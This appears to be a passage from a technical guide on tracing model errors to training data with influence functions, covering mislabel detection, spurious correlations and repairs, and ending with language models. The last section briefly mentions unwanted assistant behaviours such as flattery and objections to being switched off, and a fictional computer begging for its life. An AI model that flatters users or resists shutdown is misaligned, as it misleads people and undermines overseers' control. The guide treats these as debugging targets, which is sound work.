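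Choosing images for review requires much less accuracy than predicting the effect of a repair. An inspector who sees an unlabelled pedestrian can confirm the mistake without relying on the score. If the top 50 images contain ten such mistakes and 50 random images contain three, the scores save the inspectors time, even if they correlate poorly with the results of retraining. The team can correct the ten labels after inspecting them, but it can't say that they caused the detector to miss pedestrians until it has retrained the detector and confirmed the effect.

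## Finding mislabelled training examples

A wrong label is the easiest fault in training data to confirm, because a person can look at the example and see the mistake. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) cites estimates that 8% to 20% of the labels in real-world data sets are wrong. Part of that range is based on images collected on the web. Data that trained annotators labelled for a pedestrian detector should contain fewer errors, but there is usually too much of it for anyone to recheck in full. Reviewers can use influence scores to decide which examples to check first.

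### Why a wrong label gets a high score

Self-influence is the change in an example's own loss when the model trains without it. Leaving out a correctly labelled email changes its loss little, because the model learns the same label from similar emails. But a mislabelled email contradicts the emails most like it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls such data "one of its kind", because the model can lower its loss on that example only by training on it.

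For a logistic regression with two classes, the influence formula shows what drives the score:

$$\text{self-influence}(z) \approx \frac{1}{n} \, (1-p)^2 \; x^{\top} H^{-1} x$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives the recorded label, and $x$ is the list of input features. The first factor, $(1-p)^2$, is large when $p$ is low, much like a residual. The second, $x^{\top} H^{-1} x$, is large when the input is unusual, much like leverage. The invented figures below omit the division by $n$.

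| Email | Probability of recorded label | Unusualness of input | Self-influence | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correct label | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary, wrong label | 0.10 | 1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| Rare, correct label | 0.55 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The mislabelled email scores over 300 times as high as the ordinary, correctly labelled one, but the rare, correctly labelled email scores just as high.

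Self-influence is never negative in this model, because training on an example always helps the model to fit that example's label. The harm appears in the predictions for other examples. For a separate query, the estimate becomes

$$\text{score}(z) \approx \pm \frac{1}{n} \, (1-p_{\text{query}})(1-p) \; x_{\text{query}}^{\top} H^{-1} x$$

with a plus sign if the two labels agree and a minus sign if they differ. Suppose that someone labelled a handwritten nine as a four, and that the model misreads a similar nine. The labels differ and the inputs are alike, so the mislabelled digit gets a strongly negative score, which marks it as harmful. Self-influence can therefore find wrong labels anywhere in the data, while influence on a query finds those connected with a particular failure.

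Both scores can miss errors in a large neural network. Once the network has fitted a wrong label, $p$ is close to 1 and the gradient almost vanishes. This may explain a finding in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) that mislabelled examples can have smaller gradients than clean ones, which makes gradient-based detection fail. TracIn is less exposed to this problem if some of its checkpoints were saved before the network fitted the errors.

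### From a ranking to corrected labels

A review of the missed pedestrians' training images might go as follows:

1. Rank the images by self-influence, or by how much they harm the query.
2. Take as many from the top as the reviewers have time for, and mix in random images as in the plan for tracing the misses.
3. Ask two people to label each image from scratch, without seeing its score or its recorded label. A third person settles disagreements.
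4. Correct the label if it is wrong. Remove the image only if nobody can label it reliably, and record the reason.
5. Retrain and compare the result with a control, as for any other repair.

Reviewers are more likely to find something wrong with an image if they know it has a suspicious score. Hiding the recorded label stops them from simply agreeing with the first annotator.

Correcting a wrong label usually changes the model more than deleting the example. In the two-class logistic regression, deletion removes a pull on the parameters proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the wrong label. Correction also adds a pull towards the right label, proportional to $p$, so the two sum to 1 on the same scale. If $p$ is 0.8, correction therefore has an estimated five times the effect of deletion.

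*INFFEED* (Banerjee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this review that runs in rounds. A model first labels new texts automatically, for tasks such as detecting hate speech or sarcasm. People then check only the texts whose labels harm predictions on validation data, and the model trains again. The rounds continue until no harmful texts remain. The paper reports that people had to check only about one text in 1,000, and that the model performed almost as well as one trained entirely on human labels. The final model would still need testing on data not used in any round.

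### Wrong labels in a spam filter

Koh and Liang tested self-influence on 4,147 training emails from the public Enron1 spam collection. They flipped the labels of a random 10%, about 415 emails, and trained a logistic regression on the words in each email. They then simulated a reviewer who checks emails from highest to lowest self-influence and corrects any flipped labels, and compared this with checking in order of training loss and in random order. Across 40 repeats with different flips, the reviewer needed fewer checks to find the flipped labels with self-influence than with either alternative, and the repaired model was also more accurate on 1,035 test emails.

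The simulated reviewer never makes a mistake, unlike real reviewers. Logistic regression is also the kind of model for which influence functions work best. In a neural-network experiment, Bae and colleagues took about 6,000 MNIST digits and gave 10% of them random labels. They calculated each digit's self-influence from the proximal Bregman response, which influence functions approximate. Checking the 20% of digits with the highest scores found over 80% of the wrong labels. A reviewer checking those digits would find an error in about two of every five, compared with one in ten when checking in random order.

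Real annotation errors often have a common cause, unlike randomly flipped labels. Myrtakis and colleagues compared four ways of turning TracIn scores into a ranking, using artificial errors in three image data sets and three tabular data sets. Self-influence worked best for random flips, but it did worse when few labels were wrong and much worse when all the wrong labels were in one class.

They connect the second result with the smaller number of errors. Another possible reason is that many of the errors are similar. If a contractor never labelled people in wheelchairs as pedestrians, removing one of those examples changes little because the rest contain the same error. A team that finds a few such errors should therefore check all other examples from the same contractor, whatever their scores.

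### Nines labelled as fours, and chest X-rays

In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) tested influence functions on label errors in a single class. They kept only the fours and nines from MNIST (5,842 and 5,949 training images) and relabelled a random 20% of the nines as fours. After training a small convolutional network, they scored each training image by its average influence on the test images that the network got wrong. To save computation, they used only the diagonal of the Hessian.

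Most of the flipped nines were harmful to these predictions, and most of the other images were helpful. At one threshold, the scores flagged almost 90% of the flipped labels and only 0.40% of the rest. For one misread nine, the ten most harmful training images were all flipped nines, and the ten most helpful were all correctly labelled nines. Jørgensen and colleagues could check the threshold against a known list of flips, which a team with real data would not have. Their queries also came from the test set, whereas a safety team would have to use errors from the development data.

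The results were weaker on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. They relabelled 20% of the scans showing fluid around the lungs as showing none, then trained an 18-layer network and calculated influence for its last layer only. The mislabelled scans again tended to have more harmful scores, but so did many correctly labelled scans.

For one misclassified scan, three of the ten most harmful training scans had flipped labels. This is weak evidence that the method finds flipped labels, although Jørgensen and colleagues regard three as more than chance would produce. They flipped only positive labels, so if about half the scans were positive, about a tenth of all labels were wrong. Ten random scans would include at least three wrong labels about 7% of the time. Some of the other harmful scans contained odd patterns or artefacts, which a reviewer might want to see for other reasons.

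### How many flags are real errors

How much a flag rate of 0.40% for correct labels matters depends on how many labels are wrong. In the MNIST experiment, about 10% were wrong. The table applies the same detection rates, 90% and 0.40%, to 100,000 images with fewer errors. The table is calculated from the published rates, and Jørgensen and colleagues did not test the two lower error rates.

| Share of all labels that are wrong | Wrong labels flagged | Correct labels flagged | Share of flags that are real errors |
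|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1%, as in the experiment | 9,081 | 360 | 96% |
| 1% | 900 | 396 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 400 | 18% |

At an error rate of 0.1%, reviewers would check 490 images to find 90 errors. This is still far more efficient than checking 490 random images, which would contain about half an error on average. But deleting all 490 flagged images without checking them would discard more than four correctly labelled images for every mislabelled one. These figures are probably optimistic, because detection may get worse as errors become rarer, as it did for self-influence in tests by Myrtakis and colleagues.

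The random images in the review help show which row applies. If reviewers check 300 random labels and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, they would need to check about 3,000 and find no errors.

### Training loss and confident learning

Ranking examples by training loss takes less computation than estimating their influence, because training already calculates the loss. Mercier, Siddiqui and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Models through the Lens of Data*, compared training loss with influence functions and representer points on three time-series datasets. They flipped 10% of the labels and counted how many of the flips a reviewer would find by inspecting the top 10% of examples ranked by each method.

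| Data set | Training loss | Best influence ranking | Best representer ranking | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic anomalies | 94% | 84% | 12% | 9% |
| Pen trajectories of characters | 88% | 81% | 38% | 9% |
| FordB | 71% | 46% | 9% | 11% |

The comparison favours influence functions, because the table shows the best of six influence rankings for each data set, which was not always the same one. Ranking by loss still did better each time. It did poorly when half the anomaly labels were wrong and the model failed to learn the task. The top 10% of examples by loss then contained only 3% of the flipped labels, fewer than a random order would find.

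This contradicts the spam experiment, in which influence did better than loss, but the two experiments did not test quite the same thing. Koh and Liang used self-influence in a model that suits influence functions, whereas Mercier and colleagues used deep networks and measured influence over the whole data set or class by class. For a deep network, it makes sense to start with the loss and use an influence ranking only if it finds errors that the loss misses.

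An influence ranking may well find some mislabelled examples that the loss misses. The methods that Mercier and colleagues compared did not all find the same flipped labels, and adding an influence ranking to the loss ranking raised the share of flipped labels found in the character data from 88% to 90%. An influence ranking for a particular query can also put the label errors connected with missed pedestrians first, while the loss ranks a wrong label on a parked car just as highly.

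Confident learning is a widely used alternative. As *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes it, the method splits the data into parts and predicts the labels of each part with a model trained on the others. It then compares these predictions with the recorded labels to estimate how often annotators confuse each pair of classes. If it estimates that 50 of the images labelled "cyclist" really show pedestrians, it flags about 50 images with that label, using the models' confidence to choose them.

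Confident learning and self-influence are similar when a network has memorised all its labels. Self-influence is an example's loss when the model trains without it, minus its loss when the model trains with it. In a network that has memorised its labels, the second loss is almost zero, so self-influence is roughly the loss on an example the model has not seen. Confident learning also uses predictions for unseen examples, so the two methods probably give similar results.

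### Artificial flips and real annotation errors

*An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. Some label errors were artificial and others were made by human annotators. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct. The third column is a calculation, added because a high F1 score is easy to reach when a data set has many errors.

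| Errors | Labels wrong | F1 from flagging every image | Confident learning | Self-influence (TracIn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, flips to a random class | 60% | 0.750 | 0.765 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-10, flips to one fixed class | 30% | 0.462 | 0.964 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-10, flips to the likeliest wrong class | 10% | 0.182 | 0.850 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10, human errors | 17% | 0.294 | 0.881 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100, flips to a random class | 60% | 0.750 | 0.732 | 0.908 |
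| CIFAR-100, flips to one fixed class | 30% | 0.462 | 0.753 | 0.715 |
| CIFAR-100, flips to the likeliest wrong class | 10% | 0.182 | 0.576 | 0.618 |
| CIFAR-100, human errors | 40% | 0.573 | 0.744 | 0.774 |

The large differences all occur with artificial flips to a random class. For human errors, self-influence leads by only 0.03. TracIn ranks images but doesn't set a cut-off, so Srikanth and colleagues took the number of images to flag from confident learning. They found that a much higher or lower number would have reduced TracIn's F1 score substantially. TracIn took 10 hours on a graphics processor and confident learning took 40, but a team that needs the cut-off has to run both.

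The paper's own method applies confident learning to a simple classifier built on a pretrained image model, and takes two hours. It was among the best two methods in six of the eight tests, and the two exceptions were the tests with human errors. For human errors in CIFAR-100, the best result (0.779) came from a pretrained model that matched each image with the class names without learning from the labels. Success with artificially flipped labels is therefore a poor guide to which method will find real mistakes.

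A high detection score also does not guarantee a better model. In *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026) took image datasets with human annotation errors, removed the 5% of images that various influence methods ranked as most harmful, and retrained. When they ranked images by self-influence computed from the final parameters, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 62.0% on CIFAR-100, but only from 85.7% to 86.0% on a version of CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels. The small gain on CIFAR-10 is not surprising, because removing 5% of the data can remove at most an eighth of the errors.

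On the same version of CIFAR-10, deleting the examples chosen by influence functions with EK-FAC lowered accuracy to 83.3%, and deleting those chosen by SOURCE lowered it to 84.0%. Both methods approximate the effect of retraining more carefully than self-influence does, so a more careful approximation does not necessarily lead to better choices about what to delete. Yang and colleagues' main results include no comparison with random removal or with ranking by loss or confident learning, so they do not show that a team needs influence scores to get these gains.

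### Rare but correct examples

The rare email in the first table scored as high as the mislabelled one because its input was unusual. Myrtakis and colleagues found the same effect when they made one class rare in each of their tabular data sets by removing most of its examples. The remaining examples had high self-influence on average, although their labels were correct. In one data set, the scores from the first pass through the data were enough to identify all of them. A program that deletes examples with high self-influence would have removed the few examples from which the model could learn about that class.

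Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang studied the value of such examples in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They measure how far a model has memorised example $i$ by

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) measures self-influence as how much training on an example raises the probability that the model classifies it correctly, instead of how much it changes the loss. The paper estimates this by training thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of the data, and treats examples with high values as memorised. Some of these were mislabelled or ambiguous, and others were unusual but correctly labelled. Removing the memorised examples lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones. The paper also identifies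 test images that the models often classified correctly only because of one similar training image.

Their explanation is that natural data has a long tail of uncommon cases, many of which appear only once or twice in a training set. A model can handle similar cases later only if it has learnt the labels of those few examples. It may be impossible to tell such an example from a mislabelled one using the training data alone.

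For a pedestrian detector, rare cases might include a person in a wheelchair at dusk or someone lying in the road. Suppose that automatic deletion removes the few training images of wheelchair users, and the detection rate for wheelchair users falls from 80% to 30%. If one in 1,000 pedestrians in the test data uses a wheelchair, the overall detection rate falls by 0.05 percentage points. The improvement from removing wrong labels at the same time could easily hide that loss, so the team should compare results for each uncommon group before and after the repair.

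Average results can hide smaller losses in real data too. When Srikanth and colleagues used their method to remove suspected errors from CheXpert, the retrained model improved on several findings, particularly when they used only 5% of the training data. With a quarter of the data or more, the differences were small, but performance on one finding, lung consolidation, got slightly worse. Mercier and colleagues concluded that deleting suspected errors without inspecting them worked no better than leaving them in.

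Some methods try to separate difficult examples from wrong labels automatically. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) averages each example's margin over training, where the margin is the model's score for the recorded label minus its highest score for any other label. Other photographs of dogs help raise the margin of a difficult but correctly labelled one during training, whereas a dog labelled as a bird tends to keep a negative margin. This should help with difficult examples of common classes, but it is less reliable for the only wheelchair user in the data, because there are no similar examples to raise the margin.

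A reviewer can usually tell at a glance whether an image is mislabelled or correctly labelled but rare. The review form should therefore have a separate answer for "correct but rare", so that these images stay in the training set and the team knows which kinds of image to collect next.

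## Finding misleading patterns and unsuitable training data

A model can learn the wrong lesson from a data set even when every label is correct. In a domain mismatch, the training data comes from a different population or different conditions than the data the model receives in use. In a spurious correlation, a pattern predicts the label in the training data but has no valid connection to the task. In either case, a reviewer who checks examples one at a time will find nothing wrong. Influence scores can narrow the search, but someone still has to work out what the influential examples have in common, which is harder than spotting a wrong label.

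### Four children in a readmission model

Koh and Liang deliberately created a domain mismatch so that they would know what a good method should find. They used the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Each record had 127 features, including age group, length of stay and test results. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of these had returned. Koh and Liang deleted the records of 20 of the 21 who had not. This raised the share of children who returned from 3 in 24 to 3 in 4, although every remaining record was correct.

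A logistic regression trained on these records misclassified many of the children in the test set. Presumably, it wrongly predicted that most of these children would return. Koh and Liang first tried the common check of whether the feature marking a patient as a child had an unusually large coefficient. It did not stand out, since 14 other features had larger coefficients.

They then picked one misclassified child at random and calculated the influence of every training example on that prediction. Each of the four children remaining in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The three who had returned to hospital strongly harmed the prediction, and the one who had not strongly helped it. They also calculated how small changes to these four children's features would affect the loss on the misclassified child, and found that the feature marking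 a patient as a child accounted for much of their influence.

The gap is so wide because only these four records contain the child feature. The training loss therefore curves very little in the direction of that feature's coefficient, so each child can change the coefficient a lot. If the data had 4,000 children with the same skew, each would have too little influence to stand out, but the model would be just as wrong about children. The experiment is a favourable case because it had so few children, used logistic regression and reported a single query.

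The scores do not show how to fix the fault either. If an engineer deleted the three harmful records, the only child left in the data would be one who did not return, and the model would probably start failing to identify children who do return. The fault is that 20 records are missing from the training data, so they have no influence scores.

### Word overlap in language inference

*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) looks for a spurious correlation in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. In common training sets, a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words usually follows from it. A model should not rely on this overlap, because "the doctor paid the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer paid the doctor.

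The language model BERT, trained on 10,000 sentence pairs, reached an accuracy of 84.6%. The queries were 30 pairs from HANS, a diagnostic set in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but only half of the hypotheses follow from it. The scores refer to the label the model predicted, not the correct one, so a training pair that supports a wrong prediction is harmful in the sense used here.

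They first checked the influence scores by removing training pairs and retraining the model with five random seeds. Removing the 10% of pairs that most supported a prediction lowered the model's confidence in it by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% changed it by 0.1%. Removing the pairs that most opposed the prediction raised confidence by only 2.0%, with an uncertainty of 1.4%.

In one query, the premise was that the manager was encouraged by the secretary, and the hypothesis was that the secretary encouraged the manager. The most influential training pairs were about unrelated topics, such as price caps, but the two sentences in each pair shared many words. The model answered correctly, so an accuracy test would not have drawn attention to this case. Highlighting important words would not have helped much either, because overlap is a relation between two sentences rather than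 a property of any single word.

To measure the pattern, Han and colleagues fitted a curve to each query's influence scores $s$, expressed in standard deviations from the mean:

$$\text{overlap} \approx a + bs + cs^2$$

If $c$ is positive, overlap is high both in the training pairs that most strongly support the prediction and in those that most strongly oppose it. If overlap runs from 0 to 1, a $c$ of 0.0033 adds about 0.33 to the overlap for a training pair ten standard deviations from the mean. They fitted the same curve to the presence of negation, which often signals that a hypothesis does not follow. The table gives average values of $c$ in thousandths.

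| Queries | Word overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, model predicts "follows" | 3.28 | – |
| HANS, model predicts "does not follow" | 3.30 | – |
| 50 ordinary sentence pairs | 0.65 | – |
| HANS pairs whose hypothesis follows | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| The same pairs with "not" added to the hypothesis | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the model recognises overlap even when it predicts "does not follow". But in the first two rows, the measure is the same whether or not the model gave the answer that overlap suggests, which is a weakness. Part of the effect may be due to resemblance alone, since a query with complete overlap is likely to have a gradient similar to those of training pairs with high overlap. Han and colleagues call a shared pattern among the influential examples a "necessary" but not "sufficient" condition for saying that the model used that pattern.

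They also knew which shortcut to look for, because earlier research had identified word overlap as a likely one. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an early paper by Julius Adebayo and others, also looked for a known shortcut, a planted image background that its models learnt to rely on. For 50 queries with that background, 91% of the top-ranked 1% of training images had it too. The strength of this result depends on how common the background was. If half the training images had it, 91% is less than twice the share expected by chance, but if 5% had it, 91% is about 18 times that share.

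### Signals that the investigator does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) removed this advantage in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. The images were hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked the pre-puberty group.

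To confirm that a model had learnt the signal, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the planted class $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with signal}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

They counted a model as faulty if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and signal. They then compared the explanations that the two kinds of model produced. Influence estimates for deep networks can be inaccurate, so they ranked training examples by their influence on a simpler linear model that imitated the network. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87, so the rankings describe the network only approximately.

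When the query image contained the planted signal, the training examples ranked highest for a faulty model contained it more often, even when that signal was a blurred background. For ordinary query images, a statistical test found no difference between the rankings of faulty and normal models. An investigator therefore has to choose a query image that contains the signal, which is hard to do deliberately without already suspecting the signal.

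The second finding relied on a crude measure, the number of top training examples that belonged to the query's class. This count didn't depend on what the images showed, so it wouldn't have revealed a row of tagged X-rays that a person might notice. It can also make a faulty model look better than a normal one. This happened for queries with the signal, because the tagged images all came from one class.

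*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown signals after all. It proposes one measure for every type of explanation, whereas Adebayo and colleagues used a different comparison for each type, so the two papers disagree partly about how to evaluate explanations.

In *AIDE*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) planted labelling rules in a collection of text messages. For one rule, they added 110 French messages and labelled 88 of them as spam. They then checked how many of the top examples for a French query were also French. Across three such rules, 52% to 93% of the supporting examples returned by ordinary influence functions fitted the rule, compared with 22% to 37% for TracIn and 88% to 99% for their own method, also called AIDE. All the queries fitted the planted rule, so these results confirm that rankings can work when the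 query contains the signal, but they don't cover the harder case of a query without it.

Nematov and colleagues also found that unusual or mislabelled examples tend to appear near the top of the list for every query, hiding the examples specific to the failure. RelatIF, an influence method that discounts examples with a high loss, avoids this problem but found only 22% to 59% of the supporting messages and at most a quarter of the opposing ones. It discounted some messages that revealed the rule. Keeping such examples and comparing the list with those for other queries is safer.

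### How people read a list of examples

People are good at finding something that pictures have in common, even when the pictures were chosen at random. Suppose a reader could describe photographs by 30 unrelated attributes, such as "outdoors" or "has a person in it", and each applies to a fifth of the training set. In a random list of ten photographs, there is a 63% chance that at least one attribute applies to five or more. The reader notices that attribute but doesn't account for the other 29 that could have matched by chance.

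*AIDE* describes a model that mistook a fish for a dog. The influential training images on both sides of the decision contained people. Nematov and colleagues suggest that the model treats people as a sign of a dog, and think it reasonable to infer that more of the dog pictures than the fish pictures include people. They then found people in other misclassified fish pictures too. Their explanation may well be correct, but fish photographs often show an angler holding the catch. Without knowing how many correctly classified fish pictures include people, we can't tell whether people contribute to the errors. Counting the training images that include people would also have checked the inference about the dog pictures directly.

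Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such lists help people reject a faulty model. They asked 200 participants whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
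|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ranked training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Concept scores measure how strongly an output depends on a concept the user names in advance, such as stripes. They were the only type of explanation that led participants to reject the faulty model, and they did so only after a warning. Participants who saw ranked training examples gave a median rating of 3 in every condition. The examples may have made them more cautious, but did not help them tell a faulty model from a normal one. A trained team might do better, since only about a quarter of the participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners and another quarter had no familiarity with the field.

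The study of 31 developers by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that experience biases how developers debug. When asked how to fix an error, the developers proposed actions based on their existing theories of the cause, which came largely from past projects. For example, those who believed that the data lacked variety proposed collecting or generating more. The study also asked what a mock-up tool should calculate for the training examples. The effect of giving them more weight received 39% of responses, the effect of removing them 38%, and the effect of changing their labels 23%. Some participants tried every setting and submitted the one with the largest gain in performance. Because the study used a mock-up and asked for preferences, it does not show how often the developers' theories were wrong, but it does show why a team should write down its theory and test it.

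### From a list to a tested cause

The following procedure turns a list of influential examples into a hypothesis and then tests it:

1. Choose the failures to trace and a control set of similar cases that the model gets right.
2. Take the most harmful and the most helpful training examples for each set, and mix in random ones. Ask people to record the attributes of each example without knowing where it came from.
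3. Compare each attribute's frequency in the lists with its frequency in the whole training set, and then among training examples of the same class.
4. Write down which attribute the model is thought to rely on, and what result would count against this.
5. Change that attribute in the input, leave everything else alone, and see whether the prediction changes.
6. Retrain without the examples that carry the attribute, and repeat step 5 on the new model.

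Suppose a model classifies photographs of moles as benign or as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. It gives too many false alarms, so the team traces a random sample of them to the training images. In this invented example, 40 of the 100 most harmful training images show a ruler, eight times the 5% rate in the whole training set. Chance could not plausibly explain this difference unless the 40 images come from only a few patients.

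The type of mole might, however, explain why some training images harm the model's predictions for these benign moles. Training on melanomas pushes the model towards predicting melanoma, so it is unsurprising that 80 of the 100 harmful images show melanomas. Doctors are also more likely to measure a mole that worries them.

| Training images | Melanoma | Benign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a ruler | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
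| Without a ruler | 1,700 | 17,300 | 19,000 |
| Share with a ruler | 15% | 3.9% | 5% |

With 80 melanomas and 20 benign moles, one would expect about 80 × 0.15 + 20 × 0.039 ≈ 13 rulers, so the excess is threefold, not eightfold. If all 1,000 ruler images had been melanomas, half the melanomas would show a ruler, and 80 of them would account for all 40 rulers, leaving no excess. Yet the model would very probably use the ruler, because it would be a perfect sign of melanoma in the training data. A lack of excess within the class therefore does not show that the model ignores an attribute strongly tied to that class. The association in the table is itself a reason to test the attribute.

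According to the attribute records, 36 of the 40 ruler images come from one clinic with its own camera, so the model might rely on that camera's colours rather than the ruler. Adding or erasing a ruler in an image separates the two effects, because the colours stay the same. Each row below uses 200 images from the development data that were not in the training set.

| Change to the image | Result before | Result after |
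|---|---|---|
| Add a ruler beside a benign mole | 10 false alarms | 70 false alarms |
| Add a plain grey strip of the same size | 10 false alarms | 14 false alarms |
| Erase the ruler from a melanoma image | 180 detected | 130 detected |
| Erase an equal area of plain skin | 180 detected | 177 detected |

The grey strip and the erased skin show that editing alone has little effect, so the model is responding to the ruler. If the ten original false alarms remain, adding a ruler switches 60 of the other 190 predictions, giving a spurious score of 0.32, between the two limits that Adebayo and colleagues used. The third row matters most for safety, because the model misses 50 of these melanomas once the ruler is removed, and patients who photograph their own skin seldom include a ruler.

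The team would have been unlikely to find this fault by tracing missed melanomas. Those images lack a ruler, but so do 95% of the training images, so a list of influential training images with no rulers would look almost normal. This is a practical reason to trace false alarms as well as misses, even if only the misses are dangerous.

Editing the input shows what the trained model responds to, but not which training data caused that response. The team therefore removes all 1,000 ruler images and retrains, because the model can learn the same pattern from those outside the top 100. As a control, it instead removes 300 melanomas and 700 benign moles chosen at random and retrains with the same seeds. If adding a ruler still causes 58 extra false alarms in the control but only eight in the model retrained without ruler images, those images are the source of the fault. If the second number stays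 near 60, the team has to look for another cause, such as an earlier model from which it started training.

### Choosing a repair

The right way to fix a model's errors depends on what is wrong with the data as a whole, so knowing the cause of an error is not enough to choose a repair. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, Adebayo (2022) concludes that the explanation methods he tested give no direct way to fix a model's errors.

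**Removing examples** suits data that never belonged to the task, such as adult X-rays in a model for children or records from before a change in treatment. It works less well for the images with rulers, because the team would lose 15% of its melanomas. Deleting only the 300 melanomas with rulers might seem right from the list of harmful examples, but it would be worse. Every remaining ruler would be next to a benign mole, and the model could learn that a ruler means no cancer. Medical data is also often hard to obtain, and one user of a health-care model whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed preferred correcting records to removing them.

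**Reweighting** keeps all the images and changes how much each counts in training. It works if the data contains every combination of class and attribute but in the wrong proportions. To break the link between class $c$ and attribute $r$, one gives each example the weight

$$w(c, r) = \frac{P(c)\,P(r)}{P(c, r)}$$

where the probabilities are shares of the training set. A melanoma with a ruler gets a weight of 0.1 × 0.05 / 0.015 ≈ 0.33, and a benign mole with a ruler gets 1.29. Melanomas then make up 10% of the ruler images by weight, the same as among images without rulers. The method breaks down when a combination is very rare. In the readmission data, the one child who did not return would need a weight of 21 to stand in for all the original ones, and anything peculiar about that child would count 21 times. Reweighting may also do little in a large network that already fits every example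 almost perfectly, because a gradient near zero stays near zero after multiplication.

**Collecting more data** helps when the training set has few or no examples of some combination of feature and label. The readmission model needs more children who were not readmitted, and the skin model would benefit from more melanomas without rulers and more benign moles with them. The new images should come from several clinics, or the model may rely on some other sign of where a picture was taken instead of the ruler. Collecting data is usually the slowest and most expensive repair. Adding rulers at random to existing images of both classes is cheaper, but the model might learn to recognise the edited rulers and treat real ones as before.

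**Changing the training objective** is an option when the pattern runs through nearly all the data and new data is not available. One version adds a penalty whenever the output $f$ responds to pixels that an expert has marked as irrelevant:

$$\text{loss} + \lambda \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{ruler}} \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} \right)^2$$

Adebayo's thesis proposes a related method called model guiding. An expert annotates a small audit set with the correct predictions and the features that should matter, and an optimisation then adjusts the trained model until it matches both. Adebayo reports that this can remove a model's reliance on a spurious signal. However, someone has to identify the signal first, and a ruler in an image is much easier to mark than a slight blur.

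Sometimes the model is trained to predict the wrong target. For instance, weighting the pneumonia records by outcome cannot show how the patients with asthma would have fared without their more aggressive treatment. The team has to train the model to predict something else, such as whether a patient needed intensive care, or use data that makes it possible to estimate the effect of treatment.

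## Tracing unwanted behaviour in language models

The pedestrian detector and the skin model choose from a short list of outputs, and a person can say which output is right. A large language model writes text, and its developers may worry about dangerous advice, flattery or objections to being switched off. Influence methods still apply because language models also learn by gradient descent, but the query, the data and the possible repairs differ.

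### What changes when the output is text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. If it answers a prompt $x$ with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss on that answer is

$$L(\text{query}, \theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The team uses this formula to trace the unwanted text itself, and the formula includes no correct answer. A "helpful" example here therefore supports the unwanted behaviour, so the team might consider removing it.

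Much of this loss is unrelated to the harm. Bad career advice is also English, polite and about careers, so training on good career advice may make it more likely too. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) cancel this common part. They generate ten answers to each question, have another model score how well aligned each answer is, and weight each answer's gradient by its score minus the average for that question. For example, if four answers score 1, 2, 8 and 9, the average is 5 and the weights are −4, −3, 3 and 4. The weights add up to zero, so whatever the answers have in common largely cancels out.

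The training text behind an unwanted behaviour may have no wrong label or other error to correct. For example, a novel in which a computer begs for its life could teach a model to write such pleas. Developers also train language models in several stages. Pretraining uses up to trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Some developers add a mid-training stage with more mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Fine-tuning then uses example conversations and often people's preferences between answers. A behaviour of the finished assistant could come from any stage, and a late stage may only bring out what the model learned in an earlier one.

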